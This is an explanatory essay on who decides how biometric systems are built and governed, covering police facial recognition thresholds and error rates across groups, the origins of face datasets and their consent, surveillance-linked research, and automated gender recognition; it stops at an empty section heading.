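# Who decides how biometric systems are built and governed: AI researchers, policymakers and marginalised communities

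## What is a biometric system, and who has a say in it?

A biometric system is software that recognises or classifies people from bodily or behavioural data such as a face, a fingerprint, an iris, a voice or a way of walking. Governments use these systems to check travellers at borders, register voters and issue identity cards. Police use them to look for suspects, and phone makers build them into screen locks. The largest belongs to the Unique Identification Authority of India, whose Aadhaar identity programme had enrolled about 1.25 billion people when Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues surveyed the field in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020).

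Biometric systems make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Most of the studies in that survey found worse recognition for women. Accuracy also varied by race, with algorithms developed in Asia recognising Asian faces more easily and those developed in Europe doing better on white faces. These errors give a particular stake in biometrics to marginalised communities, meaning groups with a history of exclusion or discrimination, such as racial minorities, trans and queer people, disabled people, migrants and Indigenous peoples. Even when the software makes no mistakes, their members have reason to care who is watching them. To judge how much power they share with the researchers who design the systems and the officials who buy and regulate them, one first has to know what decisions there are to make.

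### Three tasks

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when it compares the face of the person looking at the screen with the one its owner stored at set-up.

Identification means searching a database to find out who somebody is. London's Metropolitan Police do this in shopping streets with live facial recognition. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition* page, officers use the technology in real time to locate people on a watchlist. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer searches a database of photographs using a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera.

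Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups without necessarily identifying them. For example, an advertising screen might use automated gender recognition to guess whether a shopper is a man or a woman and choose an advert accordingly.

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, makes much the same distinctions. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* also include a separate category for "remote" identification, which works without the person's active involvement and usually at a distance. This affects who has a say, because a pedestrian may not know that a check is under way, while a traveller at a passport gate does.

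### How software turns a face into a match

A digital camera records a face as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness and colour of one point. Leslie (2020), in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, explains how software turns that grid into something it can compare. Developers train a neural network on a very large set of labelled photographs. After each wrong answer, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal values to shrink the error. Over thousands or millions of examples, the network comes to respond to edges, then to eyes and noses, then to whole facial structures. What it learns depends on the photographs, and Leslie reports that until shortly before 2020 nearly all the large face datasets held too many white men and too few women and people of colour.

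The trained software reduces each face to a template, a mathematical representation of its distinguishing features. NIST, the US standards institute that tests biometric software, describes the remaining steps in its explainer *A Tale of Two Errors*. The system stores one template when a person enrols. On each later use it makes a new template, compares it with the stored one and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports a match.

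Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system treats two images as showing the same person. To measure errors, NIST runs millions of comparisons and separates the scores for images of the same person from those for images of different people. The two sets of scores overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. The false match rate is the share of different-person scores above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

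NIST suggests that one false match in 10,000 attempts might be a good setting for a phone. That rate would be far too high for a police camera, because its software compares each face with every face on the watchlist. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability *p*, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match against *N* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *p* when that product is small. With the phone's setting and a watchlist of 18,000, about five in six passers-by would be falsely matched to someone on the list.

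The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) treats the false alert rate as proportional to the size of the watchlist. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found that at a threshold of 55 the software picked out 89% of the people it should have. It raised a false alert for about one face in 5,700 with 18,000 people on the watchlist, and for one in 57,000 with 1,800. A police force that makes its watchlist ten times longer therefore wrongly flags about ten times as many passers-by, even if the software stays the same.

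### Who bears the errors

Suppose a camera scans 50,000 faces in a day, 20 of which belong to people wanted by the police. These figures are invented.

| Invented example | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted people found | 16 | 12 |
| Wanted people missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | about 50 | about 5 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | about 76% | about 29% |

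At the lower threshold, the system finds four more wanted people and flags about 45 more innocent ones, roughly eleven for each extra find. The lower threshold is worse for the innocent people flagged, while the higher one is worse for anyone the four missed people go on to harm, whom nobody can name in advance. Whether the lower threshold is worth using depends on what the wanted people have done, how carefully officers check an alert before acting, and what it is like to be stopped. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they have no special authority over which threshold a police force should use.

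Now suppose that one group makes up a fifth of the crowd and has twice the false positive rate of everyone else. At the lower threshold, its 10,000 members receive about 17 of the 50 false alerts, a third of the total. If police put the camera in a district where the group is half the crowd, its share rises to two thirds. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 faces in most operations. The invented system's overall rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, but the rate for the worse-off group is 1 in 600. The National Physical Laboratory tests for such differences between groups. At a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, it judged the Corsight software not equitable because false alerts differed significantly between groups and the worst-affected group's rate was above 1 in 1,000.

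Raising the threshold reduces the number of people wrongly flagged but does not necessarily remove the disparity between groups. A stricter threshold for the group wrongly flagged more often might remove it, but the software would first have to classify every passer-by by ethnicity.

Police forces can fairly reply that their real figures are much better than the invented ones. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports that cameras at Ilford on 6 January 2026 scanned an estimated 18,285 faces against a watchlist of 16,843 and raised 12 alerts, all of them correct. Even good figures need careful reading, because the error rate depends on what is counted. An Australian police trial scanned 1.38 million faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* gives the error rate as 0.00065% of faces scanned or 3.08% of alerts.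 A pedestrian would use the first rate to judge the chance of being wrongly flagged, and an officer would use the second to judge the chance that an alert is wrong.

Small numbers also make fairness hard to judge. In London, eight of ten false alerts from more than three million faces involved Black people. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18; if 30% were, about one time in 600. The make-up of the watchlist can also change how false alerts fall across groups, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that the force does not routinely collect demographic data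 on its watchlists.

### Seven decisions

The threshold is one decision among several in the life of a system.

| Decision | What it settles | Who usually takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for | Vendors and their clients, and researchers before them |
| Data | Whose bodies the software learns from | Researchers and vendors |
| Benchmark | What counts as success, and for which groups | Researchers, standards bodies, test laboratories |
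| Threshold | How errors divide between false alerts and misses | Vendors at first, then police or agencies |
| Purchase | Whether an agency acquires the system | Police or agencies; in some US cities, elected councillors too |
| Rules of use | Where, when and on whom | Policymakers, with police filling the gaps |
| Redress | What a wrongly matched person can obtain | Courts, regulators and the police themselves |

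Affected communities are not the usual decision-maker in any of these rows. They tend to get involved late, when officials consult on rules of use or when someone who was wrongly matched complains.

The law sometimes determines who decides. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider intends, so the company that develops the system and puts its name on it defines what it is for. Benchmarks also depend on choices, though they look more technical. Police bodies commissioned the Corsight test, and the laboratory reused images and video that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. This material covered 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and included some 180,000 custody photographs. The laboratory compared Asian, Black and White people, on the ground that these are the largest groups in the population and in arrest records. The comparisons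 left out the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, and the test did not cover disability.

Essex Police's choice of threshold is unusually well documented. The force paused its cameras after a University of Cambridge study found that the software was significantly better at identifying Black men than anyone else, so a Black man on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a white man. A later test by the National Physical Laboratory found a gap in the same direction, 94% against 86%, but it was not statistically significant. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, then advised against a threshold above 55, for fear of missing dangerous offenders. Lowering it to 51 would have raised identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, and Taylor doubted that the gain was worth it. The force chose 55. It lists its software supplier, a national police lead and an independent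 data ethics committee among those it spoke to, but no residents' group.

Organisations can buy and deploy biometric systems with less consultation than that. Police in Western Australia began a live facial recognition trial in June 2026 without consulting the state's privacy commissioner, using technology from the Japanese company NEC on a marked van (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*).

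Legislators have the most say over rules of use. The AI Act forbids categorisation that infers race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation and, with narrow exceptions, live identification by police in public places, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. Redress mostly begins with the person harmed. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom London's cameras wrongly matched, says that officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. He took the force to court, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

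Three terms group these decisions. Design authority is the power to decide what a system is for, what data it learns from and what counts as success. Policy influence is the power to shape laws, standards, budgets and purchasing. Community voice is the ability of affected people to be heard in a decision, whether or not their views bind the decision-maker. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" ranks forms of citizen participation by how much power they give citizens. The threshold is hard to place in one group because it is an engineering setting that has the effects of a policy.

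Researchers, policymakers and communities overlap. Greg Fiumara, who wrote NIST's explainer, is a government researcher whose own face was rejected by airport kiosks until one in a corner reduced the glare from a shaved head. Zoë Garbett is an elected member of the London Assembly but can only press for a halt to the cameras. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) records Garbett's warning that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities and lacks clear legal authority.

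### Deciding, setting the agenda, shaping what seems possible

A list of who takes each decision shows power only where there is a decision. In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2005) argues that political scientists had looked at power too narrowly by focusing on decisions, and he distinguishes three views of power.

On the narrowest view, power belongs to whoever prevails when people openly disagree. Robert Dahl studied New Haven this way in the 1950s, recording whose proposals succeeded, whose failed and who vetoed what. A researcher can study biometrics the same way by reading minutes, votes and correspondence. For example, British police chiefs raised a threshold to reduce bias but reversed the change a month later, after forces complained of losing leads, and the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained make clear that the forces prevailed.

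Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that power also works by keeping awkward questions from reaching a decision. Observing this means finding grievances that were never heard and tracing what stopped them. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is evidence of this kind. The ICO had only just learned of bias in the software that police use to search custody photographs, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, so it could not have objected earlier. The statement does not establish that anyone meant to hide the problem, but Bachrach and Baratz's account does not require intent. Consultation can also narrow the agenda if it is late or rushed. Western Australia's privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates made this complaint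 about the van trial, as Burt (2026) reported in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*.

The form of power that Lukes himself added prevents a grievance from forming, by shaping what people want or can imagine. Leslie makes a similar point, arguing that the apparent inevitability of facial recognition has pushed the question "Should we be doing this in the first place?" out of public discussion, which turns instead to repairing the systems already in use. For *Biometrics, presents, futures*, Lawless (2023) spent 53 hours at industry, police and academic events and read 228 written submissions to parliamentary inquiries in London and Edinburgh. Speakers who favoured biometrics often said that the public needed educating about the benefits, and they tended to assume that people who understood the technology would accept it.

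This is the hardest kind of power to demonstrate. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, complained that an analyst who claims to know a group's "real" interests can dismiss any disagreement as false consciousness. His complaint has force here because the Home Office's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* reports signs of public support for police use with the right safeguards, and explaining that support away would be condescending. Lukes answers that claims about real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence can refute. One could test whether people still support police use after learning how errors are distributed across groups, or when "do not use it" is among the options. Leslie's examples of local bans and company moratoria are also relevant because they show that the spread of the technology was not inevitable.

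Lukes later corrected his original argument on two points that matter for biometrics. Power can advance other people's interests as well as damage them, and people have more than one interest. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* credits the cameras with more than 2,100 arrests, and quotes the commissioner on offenders wanted for rape and domestic abuse. A woman in a heavily policed part of London may want the police to find the man who attacked her, and also want her son to be able to walk to the station without a camera checking his face against a watchlist.

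## Who decides what biometric research is done, and on whose data?

Researchers settle what problem the software solves, whose faces it learns from and how to score it before a police force chooses a threshold. They have rarely made those choices alone. Governments paid for much of the early work and supplied many of the photographs, and technology companies later brought staff, money and far larger collections. The people in the photographs have had the least say, and many never knew their photographs were being used.

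### Government money and the first face databases

*About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) begins its history of face datasets in 1964, when Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, programmed a computer to look for a suspect's face in a book of mugshots. The program processed about 40 pictures an hour, and its score was the number of guesses it needed as a share of all the faces in the book. Police today use software for much the same task when they search custody photographs.

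Face recognition research progressed slowly until researchers had enough images of faces to work with. The US Department of Defense and NIST spent $6.5 million on a database called FERET, which was photographed in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996. It grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, and researchers could get them on request. NIST later ran a series of tests for commercial systems, funded by the Department of Homeland Security. In 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched its own face recognition challenge.

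These funders did not need to instruct anyone, because the government offered the face images and publishable scores that a doctoral student needs. FERET, with 8,126 citations, is the most cited dataset in Raji and Fried's survey. Raji and Fried suspect that the competitions and funding attached to official benchmarks attracted academics, though they call the reasons uncertain. If they are right, the funders held the agenda-setting power that Bachrach and Baratz described. The data and the definition of success both favoured identifying suspects, so the funders did not have to argue against other purposes. Uses such as mobile devices and smart homes appear in the datasets only after 2014.

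Raji and Fried conclude that people who improve the technology must acknowledge "its legacy as a military and carceral technology". A defender of the early programmes could answer that elected governments paid for them and that their stated uses included finding duplicate passports and identifying victims of child exploitation. NIST also documented its test data more carefully than most academics did, and government-backed evaluations reported differences in accuracy by gender and age as early as 2002.

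### Nineteen thousand papers and the patents that cite them

Patents are a better guide than the origins of face recognition to what the wider field does now, because they cite the research they draw on. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023; final version published in *Nature*, 2025), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues used patents to trace the uses of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. They collected more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, the field's most influential conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

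Six members of the team read 100 of the papers and 100 of the citing patents line by line, including the pictures. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of human data it dealt with. In the *Nature* version, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to the press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* The preprint gives the breakdown.

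| Most specific data extracted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Non-human data only | 1% | 1% |

The readers also looked for any technology that left people in full control of the data about them, and found none among the 200 documents.

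For the full collection, the team had a computer flag every patent containing a word that suggested surveillance, then compared eight years of the 1990s with eight of the 2010s. The number of papers cited by at least one flagged patent rose more than fivefold. Part of the rise came from patents citing more computer vision papers overall, 664 from the earlier period and 2,327 from the later one. That alone would have raised the number three and a half times. The share of those papers cited by a flagged patent also rose, from 50% to 79%, which is better evidence that the field itself moved towards watching people. The words in paper titles changed too, from ones like "shape" and "edge" in the 1990s to "action" and "person" in the 2010s.

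### What the patent study can bear

The 90% figure comes from a sample of 100 papers from 2010 onwards that patents cite, so it describes only research that somebody thought commercially useful. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 84% and 96%. The criteria for counting a paper matter more than these limits. The readers put a paper on dividing a scene into its component objects in the "human spaces" row because its example picture showed an office. The figure also doesn't separate software that stops a car from hitting a pedestrian from software that follows a protester, since both detect human bodies. Kalluri and colleagues would reply that this is their point, because a method that detects people works for whoever uses it.

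The count of surveillance patents is weaker evidence than the hand-read sample. The preprint flags a patent if it contains any of 57 words and phrases. These include "facial recognition" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "office", "purchase" and "recommend". The team checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped misleading ones such as "store", which often meant computer storage. Ten is a small sample for this, because a word that misleads in one patent out of five has about an 11% chance of producing no bad examples in ten.

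The counting rule also raises the paper-level figures, because a paper counts as used in surveillance if any one of the patents citing it contains a listed word. About 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, just under half, contained one, yet 79% of the later papers counted. If each patent had an independent 50% chance of containing a listed word, a paper cited by two patents would have a 75% chance of counting. This somewhat weakens the evidence for what Kalluri and colleagues call a "fieldwide norm", in which most of an institution's patented papers lead to surveillance patents. In the preprint, the norm held for 74% of institutions and 83% of countries.

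Other errors make the counts too low. The software that matched patents to papers found only about 78% of the true links, and for a few patents the team could search only the abstract. The study could undercount links and still overcount surveillance, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

A patent's citation of a paper also doesn't show that the research was used in a deployed surveillance system. Inventors cite papers as background, and companies patent many things that they never build. Patent drafters also list many possible uses; one patent in the sample mentions patrols of the United States' borders with Canada and Mexico. Jathan Sadowski, whose commentary accompanied the *Nature* paper, read the results as showing an "intimate relationship" between academic research and its use by the military, police and companies. The citations establish that the relationship exists, but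 not how much any police system draws on a given paper, and they cover papers only up to 2020.

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used software to identify the research tasks named in the titles and abstracts of about 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, they report that only 5.5% of the papers named one of six surveillance tasks, a figure that looks irreconcilable with 90%. The tasks included face recognition, crowd counting and recognising the same person on different cameras. The share barely changed over the five years.

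Most of the gap comes from definitions. Acharya and colleagues left out general-purpose work such as object detection, although such methods appeared in about half of the 2019 papers. They also left out the term "video surveillance" as too broad, and they describe their estimate as conservative. They measured what researchers say they are working on, while Kalluri and colleagues measured what others could do with the result. Someone deciding whether to fund a project on object detection needs both numbers, because researchers have little control over how others later use their work.

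Kalluri and colleagues also argue that the field's vocabulary hides the people it studies. One paper in their sample classifies "objects" whose labels, in tiny print, include "person sitting". Another explains that it will use "moving object" for vehicles, animals and people, since its surveillance system may follow any of them. The substitution is explicit there, and a general term is reasonable for a general method. But when later papers adopt the term without the explanation, a funder or ethics committee reading the abstract has no reason to ask about people.

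### Who employs the researchers

Microsoft has published the most papers that contribute to surveillance patents, according to Trinity College Dublin, where study co-leader Abeba Birhane works. Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong come next. Among countries, the United States ranks first, followed by China and the United Kingdom. These are raw counts, so they favour institutions and countries that publish a lot.

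Acharya and colleagues rank China first in visual surveillance research. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 36% of the world's papers on the subject in 2015 and 42% in 2019, even though the count covered only work in English. The two rankings are compatible because one follows patents from a single conference over three decades and the other counts all papers over five years. China's lead came mostly from the volume of its computer-vision research, not from an unusual focus on surveillance. Surveillance took up 6% of its computer-vision papers, against 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

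Researchers' affiliations show that a small number of large universities and companies in a few countries make the decisions about biometric research, while the systems operate in many more countries. Affiliations give a researcher's employer and country but not race, gender or disability, so they cannot show whether the people the systems fail most often are well represented among their designers.

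### From volunteers to scraping

Early researchers had to recruit sitters, hire photographers and control the lighting, and papers of the period often mention the sitters' consent. The sitters for NIST's test in 2000 were unpaid volunteers who had been briefed on the purpose. Raji and Fried's figures show that this approach could not supply as many faces as later methods needed.

| Period | New sources of faces | Average images per dataset | Average people per dataset |
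|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | Posed photo shoots | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996 to 2006 | Larger shoots, government records | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007 to 2013 | The web, surveillance cameras | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| 2014 to 2019 | The web on a mass scale | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

The government expanded its own collections with photographs of people who had little choice about providing them. NIST's test grew from about 1,462 people in 2000 to 14.4 million in 2013. The series drew in part on the State Department's archive of photographs from Mexican visa applicants, and other government datasets used mugshots, including those of people who had since died. Visa applicants have to hand over a photograph to travel, but that doesn't mean they agree to its use in testing face recognition.

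Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, contains more than 13,000 pictures taken from the web. Researchers wanted such pictures because software trained on posed portraits failed when the light changed or somebody put on glasses. In 2014 Facebook's researchers trained a system called DeepFace on four million of its users' profile photographs. It came close to human accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and other groups concluded that they needed millions of faces too. Some searched for pictures of celebrities, and others set up cameras in a café, on a campus or in a public square.

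Scraping brought in a wider range of faces and settings, and it cost much less. But once a dataset held millions of strangers, its makers could no longer ask for permission, or even say who was in it. Raji and Fried found that the web collections shifted towards the faces that Western media show most. Attempts to fill the gaps could also do harm. To add young people to Labeled Faces in the Wild, one team searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "teenager". Such projects rarely had even the parents' consent.

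### Thirty-eight people on YouTube

Biometric research can use images of people who have good reason to fear exposure. In 2013 Karl Ricanek, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Wilmington, announced a collection of images taken from videos in which 38 trans people had recorded the effects of hormone therapy to inform other trans people. Kayser-Bril's *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* reports about 10,000 pictures, while Vice's *facial recognition researcher left a trans database exposed for years* reports more than a million frames. Privacy International, a campaign group, says the collection was justified by the possibility that a terrorist might use hormones to get past facial recognition at a border, which it considers unlikely. Later papers reprinted some of the transition photographs.

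After criticism in 2017, Ricanek told The Verge that the dataset was only a list of links to the videos. In *Feeling fixes*, Keyes and Austin audited the project and obtained the team's emails through a freedom of information request. Kayser-Bril reports that they found the videos themselves still online in April 2021, in a Dropbox folder without a password, including some that their owners had since deleted or made private. They also found that Ricanek had never sought approval from the university's ethics board, which US universities require for research on identifiable people. Several academics who received the data passed it on to students and colleagues without any oversight.

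Ricanek told VentureBeat that not everyone had consented, but that the data had never been used to train any system and that 38 people are far too few to train one. By his account, the research was about how changes in the shape of a face affect recognition, not about trans people as such. He is right about the size, and this rebuts the charge that the images helped to build a working product. But the people in the videos complained that a stranger had kept and shared the footage, and the size of the dataset is irrelevant to that complaint.

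The audit's main findings rest on emails, a missing ethics application and a working link. Anyone could have checked these, but nobody had in the years since the dataset was supposedly shelved. Some readers will still see a reason to discount the audit in the fact that Keyes and Austin are both trans and wrote about the anger and suspicion they felt as they worked.

### Taking data back

Much of what is known about face datasets comes from outsiders. Adam Harvey, a Berlin-based artist and researcher, found the trans dataset and documented dozens of others. He reports in *Origins and Endpoints* that several makers responded by withdrawing their data, deleting websites or apologising. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a huge collection of celebrity faces. Duke University researchers removed DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of people on campus, and one of its creators apologised for breaking the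 terms of the ethics approval. Stanford removed livestreamed footage from Brainwash, a San Francisco café, after one of the researchers involved asked it to, according to BusinessDay.

Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, or datasets derived from them, after their makers withdrew them in April 2019. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan read a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or a derivative. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times, which suggests about 270 and 365 uses in all. Copies of MS-Celeb-1M remained on file-sharing sites, and other researchers had built cleaned-up or cropped versions that the original makers did not control. Earlier work for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, found that the top conferences had published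 papers using the Duke data, and described its removal as "only a cosmetic response".

Microsoft said that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down because "the research challenge is over", which gave other researchers no reason to stop using their copies. The dataset's terms allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of 21 online repositories offering models trained on it released them under licences that allow commercial use. A company can download one of these models without ever handling a photograph, and the people photographed have no way to find out.

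### What consent buys

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a public collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony's AI research arm built it to test software for bias and to show that a company could collect such images properly. The paper compares FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets that researchers had used for the same purpose. Only four of them mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their makers.

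The participants submitted their own photographs after signing forms that explained how others would use the images. They described their own ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a face. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony undertakes to replace withdrawn images as far as it can. The median payment to people photographed was 12 times the local minimum wage.

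Sony's contractors collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, and the company spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform, not counting the time of 25 staff. The images that passed the checks cost about $74 each. Even at the lower price Sony paid per submitted image, a dataset of the average size for the years after 2014 would cost about $28 million. The average web dataset of those years reached that size because its makers did not pay the people in it.

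It was just as hard to check that the consent was real. The team threw out 5,855 images, a fifth of the total, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed 3,848 more because it suspected the sender was not the person pictured. It then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people, found 14 of them online and removed those too. If that rate held for the rest, about 55 more would turn up online, though some may have posted the pictures themselves. Xiang and colleagues think the good pay, and the higher rates for people who were hard to recruit, gave fraudsters an incentive.

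The FHIBE dataset can reduce the pressure to photograph more people from groups for whom software works badly. Three widely used face verification systems were less accurate for people with "she/her" pronouns, and the team traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer who knows this could make the software less sensitive to hairstyle instead of gathering more women's faces, which is the usual remedy. However, FHIBE's pictures are easier for software than real-life ones, since most subjects stand near the middle of the frame, and many systems scored better on FHIBE than on scraped images.

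Participants got control over whether their own pictures are in the dataset, which the trans YouTubers never had. They did not get a say in what Sony measures, which systems anyone tests or what those systems then do. Withdrawal may not work completely either, because FHIBE is public and Peng and colleagues' findings suggest that copies on other people's computers will outlast a request to delete. Consent also does not protect people outside the dataset, since a face recognition system with equal error rates, tested only on volunteers, can still scan a crowd that never agreed to it.

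About 45% of the images come from Africa and 71.5% from lower-middle-income countries, whose people most web datasets underrepresent. Pay of twelve times the minimum wage is generous, but people with little money will also find it harder to refuse. All 25 authors list Sony AI as their employer, with offices in New York, Zurich, Tokyo and Bengaluru. The participants were paid to contribute to a project whose aims and rules others had set.

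Money also affects who can study ethics. Sony paid for FHIBE, the most thorough consented dataset of its kind, and decided what it would contain. Because Sony published the images, critics and competitors can repeat the tests, which they could never do with Facebook's private collection. But few critics have comparable budgets. Birhane's AI Accountability Lab at Trinity received about €200,000 from the European Artificial Intelligence & Society Fund, less than a third of what Sony spent on FHIBE, excluding salaries. The patent study relied on fellowships and grants, including money from the US National Science Foundation, Science Foundation Ireland and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy.

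### Researchers who say no

Birhane wants computer-vision researchers to use "the right to conscientious objection", to cancel surveillance projects together and to put their skills into public education or advocacy. This is a lot to ask of someone who needs publications to get their next job, and the benefit depends on how many others do the same.

Of 16 people who obtained the trans dataset for reuse, one felt uneasy and did not work with it. Os Keyes told Kayser-Bril that many computer scientists still regard anything public as fair game. That is a critic's impression, and 16 people are too few to judge a profession by, but the figure is consistent with it. The one person's refusal had no effect on the project because the other 15 already had the files.

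Refusal had more effect when it came from the people who controlled the data. The researcher who asked Stanford to remove the café footage stopped the university from distributing it, which no customer in the café could have done. Even then, the footage became an embarrassment only because an outsider investigated it.

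## How do design choices leave people out?

Even with a full set of photographs, a researcher has to decide what the software should learn to tell apart, and that decision limits the answers it can give. If the only permitted answers are "male" and "female", no amount of data will let it recognise a non-binary person, someone whose gender is neither. Similarly, a door that opens only to a fingerprint shuts out anyone without a usable print.

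Ovalle, Liang and Boyd (2023), in *Should they?*, argue that choices like these build their makers' assumptions into the finished system. Researchers test the groups they think should be included, and policymakers regulate the data they consider sensitive. Texas's biometric privacy law, for example, does not count gait, the way a person walks, as a biometric identifier. Ovalle and colleagues accept that such designs may be well-intended but think unexamined assumptions can still do harm.

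### Guessing gender from a phone

Their main example is research that infers a phone owner's gender from how the phone moves. Most smartphones contain an accelerometer, which measures changes in motion, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. When the owner walks, these sensors record a repeating pattern that reflects the timing and force of each step. Researchers record volunteers, label each one male or female, and train software on the recordings. The software can then assign one of those two labels to anyone whose phone supplies the data.

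The phone measures its own motion, which depends on where the owner carries it. A phone in a trouser pocket swings with the leg, unlike one in a handbag. Some of the studies use the phone's position on the body to predict gender. But people carry phones where their clothes allow, and not every garment has pockets, so software that seems to detect something about a body may be responding partly to clothing.

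Researchers knew that clothing interfered with their measurements. One team found that people's gait changed with what they wore, and built a dataset with a fixed set of clothes. Another used outlier detection to keep unusual readings from distorting the result. Both are sensible ways to raise accuracy, but they treat variety in dress as noise. Much of that variety probably comes from people who dress differently from others with the same label, and these corrections make the software less likely to learn from them.

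The design is based on the assumptions that there are two genders, that movement or dress reveals a person's gender, and that it is acceptable to find out without asking. A non-binary phone owner can never get a correct answer. A trans man who carries his phone in a bag or a woman who wears men's jeans may get the wrong one, and a wheelchair user produces no steps to analyse.

Overall accuracy figures can hide errors that affect a small group. Ovalle and colleagues cite a 2022 Pew survey in which 1.6% of American adults were trans or non-binary. Software that was wrong about all of them and right about everyone else would still be 98.4% accurate.

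The technical argument for inferring gender is that it works as a "soft biometric", a trait too common to identify anyone but useful alongside stronger evidence. Ovalle and colleagues cite research describing a significant gain in performance from adding gender. A system that guesses gender first can also skip about half of a database when it searches for a face, but if the guess is wrong, it may search the wrong half and fail to find the person.

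*Should they?* is a position paper. Ovalle and colleagues tested no phones and describe several of the harms they fear as theoretical. Their point about non-binary people holds without an experiment, because a system with two labels cannot produce a third. Claims about misclassification and distress do require evidence, and three earlier studies provide some.

### Fifty-eight papers on gender

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers on automated gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Of these, 55 treated gender as having exactly two values, 42 as something that cannot change, and 35 as visible in the body. The last assumption was much more common in papers mainly about gender, where 23 of 28 made it. One paper's research team suspected that a photograph tagged as female showed "a man in a wig", and did not consider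 that the person might be trans.

Keyes classified the papers alone and counted implicit assumptions as well as stated ones, so another reader might have classified some differently, particularly on whether gender can change, which many papers did not discuss. The count of papers that used two gender categories is more reliable, since anyone can check which labels a dataset uses.

Other researchers then adopted gender recognition tools along with the assumptions built into them. Keyes found 12 papers that used the software in their methods, mostly to study behaviour on social networks, and none mentioned that it had only two categories. One paper compared the software's results with how Twitter users described themselves. The results matched for 82% of people who used words such as "girl" or "mom" and 86% of those who used words such as "guy" or "dad". Keyes reports that some authors treated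 such tests as a reason to use the software again.

Some papers proposed using gender recognition at the doors of toilets and changing rooms to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes argues that this would automate confrontations that trans people already face, including calls to the police. Milder uses had already reached the public. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports that some Berlin ticket machines used gender recognition in March 2019 to give women a discount for International Women's Day.

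### Testing the services on trans people

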